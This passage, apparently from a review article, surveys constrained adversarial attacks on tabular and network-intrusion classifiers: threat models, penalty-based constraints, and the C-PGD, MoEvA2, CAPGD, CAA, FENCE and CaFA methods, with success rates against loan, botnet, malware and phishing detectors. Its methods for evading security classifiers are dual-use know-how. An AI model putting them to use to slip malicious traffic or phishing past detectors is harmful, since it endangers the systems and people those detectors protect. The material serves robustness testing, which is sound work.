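This evidence is suggestive, but it can't rule out more sophisticated attacks. Victims may not notice or report a successful attack, and any page that fooled the detector completely would be missing from a sample of uncertain cases. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

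In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their domain expertise. Neither team had access to the model's internals, but both understood web pages. The contest therefore supports assuming, when testing a model, that an attacker knows the object's format but not the details of the features.

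*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders have neither the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector nor a way to query it, so the most practical attacks are blind changes to the traffic. Even a blind change has to leave the connection working, which takes some knowledge of the protocol.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%. More than a third of the participants allowed no queries, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100.

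The survey covered access to training data, inputs, model parameters and outputs, but not what outsiders know about the rules the data must follow. Grosse and colleagues note that a black-box attacker needs to know the "rough nature of the data", and suggest that for images, a few pictures of the right kind may be enough. A rough idea would help an attacker little with a loan record whose fields are linked by a formula.

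Their figures are more useful for judging whether attackers can get sample data. Only 6.6% of participants said their training data was public, while 71.6% said outsiders had no access to it. But among those who kept their data closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could look for similar data. These figures are averages over many industries, and only 4.8% of participants worked in finance and insurance, so they are a weak guide to lenders.

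### How cheaply an attacker can learn a format

A specialist can learn a public format in a few hours. To check its tool, *Validating Network Protocol Parsers* used message formats written out by hand from the standards for nine internet protocols. Reading the standard and writing out the format took half an hour for IPv4 and six hours for BGP-4, which has a 104-page standard and took the longest of the nine.

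Language models now do much of this work. In the same study, a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, extracted the formats from the standards:

| Type of constraint | Number in the standards | Share the tool found | Share of its output that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a single field | 189 | 82% | 98% |
| Between fields | 25 | 44% | 73% |

Constraints between fields were harder to extract because the standards often leave them implicit or spread them over several sections. The percentages in that row are rough because there were only 25 such constraints, and current models may well do better. *CornerCase* (2026) also uses a language model to extract constraints from RFCs, including constraints between fields.

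*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a program that translates OpenAPI specifications, a standard way of documenting web services, into patterns a computer can check. If a service has such a specification, an attacker could get most of its format constraints automatically, without a language model.

Many tables have no specification, but column descriptions and sample rows can reveal their rules. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, gave this material to two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared asking once for the constraints with using a longer procedure. In the longer procedure, a program tests each proposed rule on all the available data and returns rows that break it, so the model can revise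 the rule.

To score the results, they used the rules to separate genuine rows that the models had not seen from rows that broke a known constraint. These are the shares of violations that the rules caught:

| Type of constraint | GPT-5.6 Luna, one request | GPT-5.6 Luna, with testing | Claude Sonnet 5, one request | Claude Sonnet 5, with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 95.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 99.6% |
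| Inequalities | 68.4% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 91.9% |
| Rules about categories | 44.2% | 97.4% | 44.2% | 96.3% |

Equations were easy even without testing, but they came from basketball statistics, whose formulas are widely known. A lender's private ratios could be much harder. For rules about which categories can occur together, testing raised the share of violations caught from less than half to nearly all. *Mixed-Type Relational Database Synthesis with Graph-Prompted Language Model* (2026) likewise warns that a model asked directly for every dependency in a database can return an incomplete and inaccurate list.

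Zhao and colleagues supplied detailed descriptions of the columns and expect worse results where these are missing or ambiguous. They also had plenty of data for testing the rules. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who has both documentation and records, and don't show how much a model could recover from field names alone. A rule that passes the test may still be false, since it may fit all the available rows by chance.

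These studies were all meant to test software, call web services correctly or generate artificial data, and none attacked a classifier. But an attacker could use the same methods without being a domain specialist. This weakens the case for treating a documented constraint as unknown just because it is tedious to work out.

### Should testers assume the knowledge anyway?

A tester can assume the attacker knows a constraint even when it is doubtful where the attacker would learn it. Many testers already do this for simple structural constraints, such as types and ranges, which Dyrmishi and colleagues count in 38 of 53 studies. The main disagreement is over private features and relations between fields.

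The usual reason for assuming that an attacker knows the data format is to test the worst case. If a model withstands a thorough attack by someone who knows every rule of the format, attackers who know less should not do better. A tester who withholds a rule from the attacker risks making the model look safer than it is.

Critics reply that the worst case may be very unlikely. A lender told of a 97% success rate will want to know whether an ordinary borrower could achieve it or only one of the lender's own engineers. This is a good reason for testers to describe the attacker precisely, but not to leave out the worst case.

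Pierazzi and colleagues justify assuming that the attacker has full knowledge by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By analogy, a classifier's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what designers should not rely on, so it can justify testing against an attacker with full knowledge without showing that such an attacker is realistic. However, data constraints make worse secrets than keys, because a lender cannot change the arithmetic of a loan the way a cipher's owner can replace a leaked key. This does not settle whether hiding the format still gives some protection.

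The strongest argument for assuming that an attacker knows a public data format is that they could learn it in an afternoon. This argument does not apply to the feature extractor, because even an attacker who had read every relevant RFC would have to guess some of a network detector's features.

Even if experts can guess the features well, a threat model based on such guesses should assume only partial knowledge of the data format. Apruzzese and colleagues consider some knowledge of the features realistic, but guessing the features gives an attacker only an approximate idea of the constraints. For example, an attacker might correctly guess that a detector uses the duration of a connection and still not know the upper limit on that duration.

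The other main objection is that assuming too strong an attacker misleads defenders. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that organisations may spend money on unrealistic threats and neglect more serious ones. The many papers on successful attacks could also convince them that no machine-learning detector is reliable. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues add that attackers with limited knowledge are more common, so defences against them are worth having even if they stop nobody else.

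This objection is convincing when the attacker can read the model's parameters or send unlimited queries. It is weaker when the attacker is only assumed to know the data's constraints, which are often public or enforced by the receiving system. An attack that ignores these constraints can also lead defenders to train a model to resist records that could never reach it.

The objection holds for constraints that exist only in private features. For these, the tester should estimate how much money and effort an attacker would need to learn them. An attacker who would have to buy a commercial detector and rebuild the target's network to learn one rule will usually choose an easier attack.

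## Testing with an attacker who knows the constraints

To simulate an attacker who knows every constraint, a tester must write the constraints in a form an attack algorithm can use. A check that only accepts or rejects records is little help, because it doesn't show which change would make a rejected record possible. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues instead gave each constraint a *penalty*, a number that is zero when a record obeys the constraint and grows as the record gets further from obeying it.

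### Turning constraints into penalties

The tester first writes the constraints in a small formal language. An expression can contain constants, the fields of the record, their original values and the four arithmetic operations. A constraint either compares two expressions or lists the values a field may take, and the tester can combine constraints with "and" and "or". Because expressions can include original values, the tester can also limit how a field changes, for example by allowing the attacker to add network connections but not remove them.

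Each constraint then translates into a penalty:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| a = b | The difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| a is one of several values | The distance from a to the nearest of them |
| Constraint 1 and constraint 2 | The sum of the two penalties |
| Constraint 1 or constraint 2 | The smaller of the two penalties |

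The impossible loan from the first section has a term of 60 months and an instalment of 332.14. The formula gives 222.44, so the penalty is 109.70. If an attack lowers the instalment by 100, the penalty falls to 9.70, which shows that the change went in the right direction.

The size of a penalty depends on the units of the fields. A record with two more open credit accounts than total accounts gets a penalty of only 2, although it is just as impossible as the loan. Simonetto and colleagues assume that every field lies between 0 and 1, which reduces this problem.

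The wording of a constraint matters too. For this loan, a tester could write the instalment rule as "either the term is 36 months and the instalment is 332.14, or the term is 60 months and the instalment is 222.44". The impossible record misses the first case by 24 and the second by 109.70, and the penalty for an "or" rule is the smaller of the two. The easiest way to remove that penalty is to change the term back to 36 months, which undoes the attack.

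A violation of a strict inequality can produce a penalty so small that a check misses it. In the phishing data, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. A tester might write this as "the number of 'http's is at most 0, or the number of slashes is more than 0". An address with one "http" and no slash misses the first part by 1 and the second by only τ, a small constant. The penalty is the smaller of the two, so a check that ignores tiny penalties would accept the address. Writing "at least 1" instead of "more than 0" raises the penalty to 1.

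### Two attacks that use the penalties

Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks on these penalties. C-PGD adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack from the first section, and needs white-box access. At each step, PGD follows the gradient, the direction that raises the model's error fastest, and pulls the record back if it is now too far from the original. C-PGD does the same with a different quantity:

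model's error on the altered record − sum of the penalties

The penalties reduce or cancel the benefit of a step that raises the model's error but breaks a constraint. Some penalties are not convex, so C-PGD leaves them out of the gradient and corrects the affected fields after each step.

The other attack, MoEvA2, needs only the model's probability for each record. It is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate records over many generations:

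1. The population starts as copies of the original record, which already obeys the constraints. Random starting records worked less well.
2. The algorithm makes new candidates by swapping blocks of fields between existing ones and changing some values at random. It keeps each value within its range and leaves alone any field the attacker cannot change.
3. It scores each candidate on the model's probability for the true class, the distance from the original and the total penalty. Lower is better for all three.
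4. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats, where beating means being at least as good on every score and better on one. The survivors form the next generation.

C-PGD combines error and penalties in one number, so a large gain in error can outweigh a broken constraint. MoEvA2 scores them separately, so it can keep both a feasible record that does not yet fool the model and an infeasible one that does, and combine them later.

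### Results on loans, botnets, malware and phishing

Simonetto and colleagues ran both C-PGD and MoEvA2 on neural networks. They ran only MoEvA2 on random forests, which have no gradients for C-PGD to follow. For comparison, they also ran standard attacks that ignore the constraints, using PGD on the networks and an adaptation of an older attack on the forests.

| Model under attack | Standard attack, raw success | Standard attack, feasible success | C-PGD, feasible success | MoEvA2, feasible success |
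|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 22.20% | 0% | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Botnet, neural network | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Loans, random forest | 11.86% | 0% | – | 41.51% |
| Botnet, random forest | 13.02% | 0% | – | 5.41% |
| Malware, random forest | 51.99% | 0% | – | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 11.25% | 8.50% | – | 31.89% |

A raw rate can be too low or too high, as the second section explained. Here, the raw rate is less than a quarter of MoEvA2's feasible rate on the loan network but more than double that rate on the botnet forest.

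C-PGD's goals also seem to have conflicted. On the loan network, 61.68% of its records were feasible and 22.03% fooled the model. If the two outcomes were independent, about 13.6% of the records would have met both goals, but only 9.85% did.

Repairing PGD's output with a solver, as described in the first section, failed in a different way on each network. On the loan data, the solver found a feasible record within the permitted distance for only 2.43% of applications. On the botnet data it always found one, but the model classified every repaired record correctly. The solver uses only the constraints and the distance, so it can move a record back to where the model classifies it correctly.

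C-PGD failed on the botnet data because the data has 360 relations between fields. Each relation adds a penalty with its own gradient, and these gradients can point in different or even opposite directions. The penalties cut the rate at which the attack fooled the network from plain PGD's 100% to 17.57%, and C-PGD still didn't produce a single feasible botnet record. Doubling the number of steps made no difference.

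More computation did help MoEvA2. On the botnet network, it succeeded on only 12.92% of records after 100 generations, but on 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. On the loan network, it reached 95.45% after 50 generations. A tester who chose 100 generations because that worked for loans would have concluded that the botnet detector was fairly safe. It is therefore worth increasing the search budget until the success rate stops rising, and reporting the rate at each budget.

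### Changing linked fields together

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) had already used gradients successfully on botnet traffic from the same source. Its method needs no penalties because each step moves from one feasible record to another.

FENCE groups linked fields into families. At each step, it picks the changeable field with the largest gradient. If the field belongs to a family, it changes the family's main field first and then recalculates the others to match. If the new record is too far from the original, FENCE halves the change and tries again.

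In the botnet data, each family contains statistics about the traffic on one network port, such as the total number of bytes and the longest and shortest connections. The attacker can only add connections. When FENCE adds connections, it chooses a number of packets, keeps the bytes and duration within the range possible for that many packets, and updates the totals, minima and maxima.

At the larger distances tested, the attack succeeded on 99% of the botnet records and never needed more than 12 extra connections. In one example, each new connection sent 87 packets of 1,292 bytes. An intruder could plausibly add these connections, since the traffic can go to a computer they control.

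This suggests that gradient attacks can succeed even under many constraints. However, Chernikova and Oprea attacked a different network and allowed a distance of up to 16, while Simonetto and colleagues allowed 4, so the success rates are not directly comparable. FENCE also takes more work to set up, because the tester has to define the families and write a procedure for updating each one, whereas C-PGD and MoEvA2 need only the list of constraints.

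### CAPGD and CAA

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) returned to C-PGD to find out why it did so badly. They suspected that part of the problem was its step size, which shrinks on a fixed schedule whether or not the attack is making progress. Their new version, CAPGD, halves the step only when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have helped or the best result has stopped improving. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction.

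They also thought that C-PGD might get stuck among impossible records, so CAPGD recalculates any field that an equation determines, such as the instalment, after every step. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. An earlier version of the paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), notes that CAPGD also improves on C-PGD by returning the best record it has found, which C-PGD may discard for a worse one.

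The results use *robust accuracy*, the share of records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An infeasible record counts as correctly classified. Since the attack leaves alone any record that the model already gets wrong, robust accuracy converts to a feasible success rate among the records attacked:

feasible success = (accuracy before − robust accuracy) / accuracy before

On RLN, a neural network for loans, accuracy stayed at 68.3% under C-PGD but fell to 0.2% under CAPGD, a feasible success rate of 99.7%. The accuracy of STG, a network that learns which fields to use, fell only from 66.4% to 55.5%, a success rate of about 16%.

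CAPGD can still fail when the data has many constraints. On the botnet data, it did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks tested. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy therefore combined it with MoEvA2 in an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD failed. CAPGD is 75 times faster than MoEvA2, so each record it succeeds on saves a lot of time. CAA was the best attack in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, and it was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone.

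### Tabular foundation models

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used CAPGD and CAA to attack tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. To classify loans, such a model takes a set of labelled loan records as context and predicts the label of a new record without further training. The attacker had full access to the model, the context and the constraints.

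The table gives accuracy on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are the foundation models, and XGBoost is a widely used model built from decision trees.

| Model | Loans: no attack | Loans: CAPGD | Loans: CAA | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
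| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | – | 10.3% | 97.4% | – | 16.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | – | 27.5% | 95.9% | – | 48.3% |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. STG was also more robust than the foundation models on a third dataset, of intensive-care patients, where its accuracy under CAA was 63.6%, compared with about 31% for both foundation models.

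TabICL's results on phishing addresses show the danger of relying on one attack. Under CAPGD it looks like the most robust model in the table, with 82.9% accuracy, but adding the search lowers its accuracy to 20.2%. The attacker has the same knowledge of the constraints in both tests. A tester who ran only the gradient attack could easily have attributed the higher accuracy to the model's robustness.

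The botnet data, where CAPGD had failed, are missing from this comparison because they have more fields than the foundation models can handle.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a recent test that does not include constraints, compares five white-box attacks on 11 datasets. It defines what the attacker knows in terms of the model and its training data. It scores each attack on its success and on how hard its changes are to notice, for example how few fields it alters. The impossible 60-month loan would score well on the number of fields altered, since only the term has changed. Such scores are useful if a person will look at the records, but they cannot replace a feasibility check.

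### Attackers who see only labels

MoEvA2 needs no gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities and many queries. Each generation queries the model on a new batch of candidates, so 1,000 generations take well over 1,000 queries per record. Many organisations in the survey by Grosse and colleagues allow outsiders few queries or none, so MoEvA2 is better suited to a tester with unrestricted access to the model.

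The label-only attack by Kazoom and colleagues, introduced in the second section, searches for the boundary between two labels. It first ranks the fields by SHAP values, a common measure of how much each field contributes to a prediction. It then changes influential fields by increasing amounts until the label flips. Next, it repeatedly halves the gap between the last record with the old label and the first with the new one. Finally, it moves fields back towards their original values as far as it can without losing the new label.

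A repair step returns each altered field to valid values during the search. An attacker who sees only labels has to repair each record before querying the model, so that the label belongs to a record the attacker could really submit. Repairing only the final record risks the same failure as adding a solver to PGD.

The attack had a 100% success rate on three of the five datasets, whichever model it targeted. Two of those results mean less than they seem to, because the attack can change the correct answer, so the model's new answer may be right. One of the two datasets describes finished games of tic-tac-toe, where changing a square can change who has won. The other describes a balance with weights on each side, where changing a weight can change which way it tips.

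Two other details make the attack hard to judge. Kazoom and colleagues report no separate feasibility rate, so readers have to trust that the repair step always worked. Their count of the queries the attack needs also leaves out those used to estimate SHAP values, and an attacker who sees only labels would need many of these.

### Attackers who cannot query the model

An attacker with no access to the target has to attack a surrogate model and hope that the adversarial examples transfer. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this on network traffic in 2020, and *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, gives a fuller account.

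Their attack changes the most influential field and then adjusts others to make the record feasible again. For example, if it switches the service in a UDP record to FTP, which only runs over TCP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and clears any fields that TCP records do not use. The next section covers how the constraints were derived from the data.

They split one dataset, NSL-KDD, into five parts and trained a neural network on each. They attacked each network and tried the successful examples on the other four, and on other types of model. They also built a single change to six fields that an attacker could apply to any record. The ranges below cover all five source networks:

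| Target | Change computed for each record | Same change for every record |
|---|---|---|
| Another neural network | 51–93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 24–49% | 65–98% |
| Support vector machine | 34–55% | 82–93% |
| Decision tree | 25–41% | 16–50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 17–44% | 19–59% |

The individual changes may transfer less well because the attack stops as soon as the first model gives the wrong answer. The record is then only just over that model's decision boundary, and a slightly different model may still classify it correctly. The single change works so well partly because the data are lopsided. For example, nearly all records whose service is IRC, a chat protocol, are benign, so setting that one field does much to disguise an attack.

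Adversarial examples that obeyed the constraints still transferred. On road-sign images, which have no such constraints, the individual changes transferred to another neural network at most 3% of the time. But the image dataset also has far more fields and is less lopsided, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints.

Sheatsley and colleagues point out that transferability is not the same as a black-box attack, because their surrogates were not trained on the target's outputs. The surrogates also had the same columns as the target, data from the same source and the full list of constraints. This attacker has no access to the model and complete knowledge of the constraints, and so belongs in the bottom left corner of the grid from the second section.

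The choice of surrogate can matter more than access to the target. In the loan tests by Djilani and colleagues, examples computed on a neural network called VIME cut TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, slightly lower than a direct attack on TabICL did. Examples computed on STG left it at 52.2%, probably because the attack rarely fooled STG itself. An attacker who cannot query the target has no way to tell which surrogate will work.

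Djilani and colleagues also gave the attacker less data. They used the same foundation model as surrogate and target, but with different context records. On the patient data, a tenth of the target's context worked almost as well as all of it. On the loans, a separate sample from the same source worked better than the exact context. On the phishing addresses, the exact context did help. The attacker always had the full list of constraints, so only their knowledge of the records varied.

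### Control over only a few fields

An attacker who knows every constraint may still be able to change very little. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this by freezing randomly chosen fields of the NSL-KDD records. They attacked 317 records that the model classified with high confidence, each with 55,723 different sets of frozen fields, for a total of more than 17 million attempts.

The success rate began to fall when the attacker was limited to about 12 of the 41 fields. With only five, it was still just under 50%. This was a white-box attack, so a black-box attacker would probably do worse. The published repair step can also clear a frozen field when it switches protocols, so the true rate for five fields may be somewhat lower.

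The fields a real attacker controls are not a random selection. By Li's count, the sender of the traffic directly sets 20 of the 41, well above the number at which the success rate started to drop.

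## Testing with an attacker who learns the constraints from sample data

An attacker who has never seen a lender's documentation may still have a few thousand of its loan records. The records show which terms occur, how large the loans get and roughly how the instalment rises with the amount. An attacker who infers rules from these records will get some right, miss others and believe a few that are false.

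To simulate this attacker, a tester needs an algorithm that extracts constraints from records and an attack that uses them. Sheatsley and colleagues built both in 2021, and Ben-Tov and colleagues later built their own for CaFA. Both attacks have white-box access to the model, so the attacker has to learn only the constraints. The two teams disagree about how much constraints protect a model, and the answer depends heavily on how good the extracted constraints are.

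### Valiant's algorithm

Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a genuine record breaks. Each rule is a *clause*, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold.

Take network records with two fields, the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the service. SSH, for remote logins, runs only over TCP in this example. NTP, which sets clocks, runs only over UDP, and DNS, which looks up addresses, runs over either. Every clause has the form "the protocol is this one, or the service is one of these". There are two protocols to name and six ways to pick one or two of the three services, which makes 12 clauses. Four genuine records are enough to delete ten of them:

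| Genuine record | Clauses it deletes | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|
| SSH over TCP | "UDP, or a service from a list without SSH" | 9 |
| DNS over TCP | "UDP, or a service from a list without DNS" | 7 |
| DNS over UDP | "TCP, or a service from a list without DNS" | 4 |
| NTP over UDP | "TCP, or a service from a list without NTP" | 2 |

The clauses that survive are exactly the rules of the example:

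- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP. This forbids SSH over UDP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS. This forbids NTP over TCP.

The algorithm doesn't need examples of impossible records, which datasets rarely contain. But a single corrupted record showing SSH over UDP would make it delete a true rule that no later record could restore.

A clause can only list values, so the algorithm first divides each numerical field into a handful of ranges. It cannot detect differences between values in the same range. If instalments of 222.44 and 332.14 fall into the same range, no clause can distinguish the possible 60-month loan from the impossible one.

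Each clause has a condition for every field, so the number of candidate clauses grows exponentially with the number of fields. Sheatsley and colleagues kept only 11 of the 41 fields in NSL-KDD, the intrusion-detection dataset, and 10 of the 48 in a set of phishing pages. The 11 fields include neither protocol nor service, so the algorithm could not have learned the rules in the example from them. The algorithm learned 5,330 constraints from the network records and 1,995 from the phishing pages. For the network data, sorting the numbers into ranges took most of three days, and deleting clauses then took about three minutes.

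To check whether the constraints made sense, the researchers tried inputs that break rules known to experts. The algorithm had learned, for example, that a rejected connection transfers no data. It had also learned some patterns in how errors spread across destinations that appeared almost only in probe attacks. These patterns hold in the dataset but may only reflect how those particular attackers behaved.

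### Strict and loose rules

In the protocol example, a clause could list up to two services. The tester chooses this maximum, k, which determines how strict the learned constraints are. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two fields of four values each and a sample that contains four of the 16 possible combinations. With k = 1, the learned constraints accept seven combinations. With k = 2 they accept five, and with k = 3 they accept only the four in the sample.

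At the highest setting, the learned constraints accept only records that appear in the sample. If the sample is clean, they reject every impossible record, but they also reject every genuine record the attacker hasn't seen. An attacker who followed them could only submit copies of existing records.

Sheatsley and colleagues chose k = 1 to test the worst case, because it gives the loosest constraints and so restricts an attacker least. Ben-Tov and colleagues add that computation takes too long in practice at higher values of k.

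The protocol example shows the drawback of k = 1. Only six clauses are possible, and all are deleted because each is violated by at least one of the four genuine records. For example, DNS over UDP violates "the protocol is TCP, or the service is SSH". With no rules left, SSH over UDP counts as feasible. The attacker in this worst case is strong partly because the test lets them submit records that could not exist.

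### Repairing altered records with a solver

Once the algorithm has learned the constraints, the attack has to satisfy them. Sheatsley and colleagues let an ordinary attack alter the record first and then repaired the result, a step they call *projection*:

1. For each field of the altered record, count how many clauses its value satisfies.
2. Release the fields with the lowest counts, up to 20% of all fields, and keep the others fixed. In both datasets this means two fields at most.
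3. Run DPLL, a classic search algorithm named after its inventors (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland). It tries a value for one released field, then for the next, and goes back to try another value whenever it reaches a contradiction.
4. Stop when the record satisfies every clause or no options remain.

The limit on released fields keeps the repaired record close to the one that fooled the model. But DPLL does not use the model when making repairs, and neither does the solver that Simonetto and colleagues used, so the repaired record may no longer fool the model.

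The researchers suspected that PGD, the standard gradient attack, was badly suited to this repair because it changes nearly every field a little. They designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes one field per step. CSP calculates how much changing each field would raise the model's score for the wrong class while lowering its scores for the others. It then changes the most influential field slightly and repeats. A record with few altered fields tends to break few rules, so the solver has less to repair.

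An alternative is to enforce the constraints at every step, as several attacks in the previous section do. Sheatsley and colleagues tried this early on and found that the attack sometimes got stuck, because the feasible records formed small, separate regions around the original and the attack could not move between them.

### What the 2021 tests found

After 10 steps, nearly 60% of PGD's records broke a learned constraint, compared with at most 10% of CSP's. With more steps, PGD's share rose as high as 82%, the figure quoted in the first section. DPLL repaired almost all of CSP's records but failed to repair about 40% of PGD's phishing records.

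On the phishing data, requiring adversarial examples to be feasible restored 34% of the model's accuracy under PGD. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints add robustness, even though the model had no defenses.

They counted any record that was still infeasible after projection as correctly classified. This is reasonable for measuring whether the attack got through, since a system that checks its inputs would reject an impossible record. But the 40% of phishing records that DPLL could not repair might account for the whole gain in accuracy. Ben-Tov and colleagues quote the 2021 result for PGD as 60% feasible and 60% both feasible and misclassified. On those figures, nearly every record that the solver repaired still fooled the model.

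A failed repair also proves little about the model. DPLL could change only two fields, and it started from wherever PGD had stopped. There may have been a feasible adversarial example nearby that required changing a third field or taking a different search path. The 34% is therefore specific to this attack and repair procedure, and a better attack could lower it.

### Denial constraints

CaFA learns a different type of rule, the *denial constraint*, which lists conditions that cannot all hold at once for two records. *EviDC* (Zhou, Han and Wan, 2026) gives examples from a table of employees: no two people have the same ID, and nobody is at a lower level than a colleague who was hired later.

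Comparing records may seem an odd way to decide whether a single record is possible, but it works well for loans. A loan cannot have a higher instalment than another if its amount and interest rate are no higher and its term is no shorter. In the form of a denial constraint, these four conditions cannot all hold for loans A and B:

- A's amount is at most B's.
- A's interest rate is at most B's.
- A's term is at least B's.
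- A's instalment is more than B's.

Suppose the sample contains a genuine loan of 12,000 at 1% a month over 60 months, with an instalment of 266.93. The impossible record from the first section is for a loan of only 10,000 at the same rate and term, but its instalment is 332.14. All four conditions hold, so the attacker can tell, without knowing the formula, that the record is infeasible.

The comparison is rough, though, so a false instalment of 240 would pass because it is below 266.93. An attacker could catch it only by comparing it with a closer loan, such as a genuine one of 10,500. Denial constraints of this kind approximate the formula, and the approximation improves as the attacker collects more loans.

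Unlike Valiant's clauses, these rules work on the original numbers without sorting them into ranges. They can also tolerate exceptions. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits, Heidari and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the benefit with a table of 15 people in which, with the exception of two pairs, people with higher incomes pay more tax than others in their state. An algorithm that allows no exceptions has to add conditions until the rule fits, and these may be irrelevant, such as requiring that nobody involved is called Julia. Allowing a few exceptions lets the algorithm find the sensible rule that people with higher incomes pay more tax within a state.

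The share of exceptions depends on whether one counts pairs or people. The two pairs make up 0.95% of all comparisons in the table, but removing them would require deleting two of the 15 people, or 13.3%. A 5% limit therefore accepts the rule when applied to pairs and rejects it when applied to people. Ben-Tov and colleagues set a 1% limit for CaFA, but they describe it in one place as a share of pairs and in another as a share of records. Anyone repeating the test should first settle which share the limit refers to.

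### How CaFA mines, ranks and applies its rules

CaFA extracts the rules with FastADC, an existing program for finding denial constraints that allow exceptions. To keep the running time manageable, CaFA only allows rules that compare a field with the same field in another record, as the loan rule above does.

FastADC finds far too many rules to use. In principle, CaFA would also have to compare every altered record with every record in the training data for each rule. It therefore selects both rules and comparison records:

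1. Take the 10,000 shortest rules, since short rules are less likely to be accidents of the data.
2. Score each rule on its length, on how many of its conditions typically hold across the data, and on how many pairs and how many records break it. The researchers chose the weights by looking at the rankings that different weights produced.
3. Keep the best rules, usually 5,000.
4. For each rule, keep the comparison records that agree with it best. The standard setting keeps just one.

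One of the attack's two parts, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables by scaling each step to the field's range, so that changes in age and account balance are of comparable size. It rounds whole-number fields after each step. For a categorical field, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and switches to the value with the largest total, which keeps the one-hot coding valid throughout. No numerical field may change by more than a thirtieth of its range.

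An optional extension, CWL0, reduces the number of altered fields. It runs TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the field that contributed least, and stops when the attack fails or after 30 runs. On records where the attack succeeds, this can halve the number of altered fields.

CaFA then repairs the record with the Z3 solver. Like the 2021 method, it releases the fields whose values satisfy the fewest constraints. It searches for the smallest number of fields that makes a repair possible, up to half of all fields, rather than releasing a fixed share, so that the repair disturbs the attack as little as possible.

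Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA against neural networks on phishing pages, a bank's marketing records and Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income. CaFA outperformed MoEvA2 and C-PGD, the two attacks from the previous section, when all three used the same denial constraints. On the phishing pages, for example, CaFA's TabPGD with projection had a feasible success rate of 67.0%, compared with 43.5% for MoEvA2 and 3.4% for C-PGD.

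### How good are the learned constraints?

How much a success rate under learned constraints means depends on how good the constraints are. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of their constraints using 1,500 bank records that they had left out of the mining.

The researchers estimated completeness as the share of these genuine records that the constraints accepted. To estimate soundness, they needed records known to be impossible. They took four rules that earlier researchers had written for this dataset, altered genuine records to break one rule at a time, and counted how many of the altered records the learned constraints rejected.

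| Constraint set | Number of constraints | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

A hundred denial constraints did about as well as 51,000 clauses from Valiant's algorithm. Larger sets of denial constraints caught more impossible records but also rejected more genuine customers, and the largest set rejected six out of seven. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set with the highest harmonic mean of completeness and soundness.

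When soundness is low, a "feasible" verdict is almost useless. Valiant's constraints accepted about 92% of the records that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. An attack that ignores the constraints might produce 1,000 records, half of them impossible. If the measured rates apply, Valiant's constraints would accept about 496 of the possible records and 461 of the impossible ones. About 48% of the accepted records would then be impossible, compared with 50% with no check. With the chosen denial constraints, the figure would be about 22%.

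An attack that uses the same constraints can do worse than this, because it fits its records to them even where they allow invalid records. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which uses CaFA to test other types of model on the same three datasets, describes CaFA as ensuring that inputs are valid. That description is too strong, since soundness on the bank data is 75.1%.

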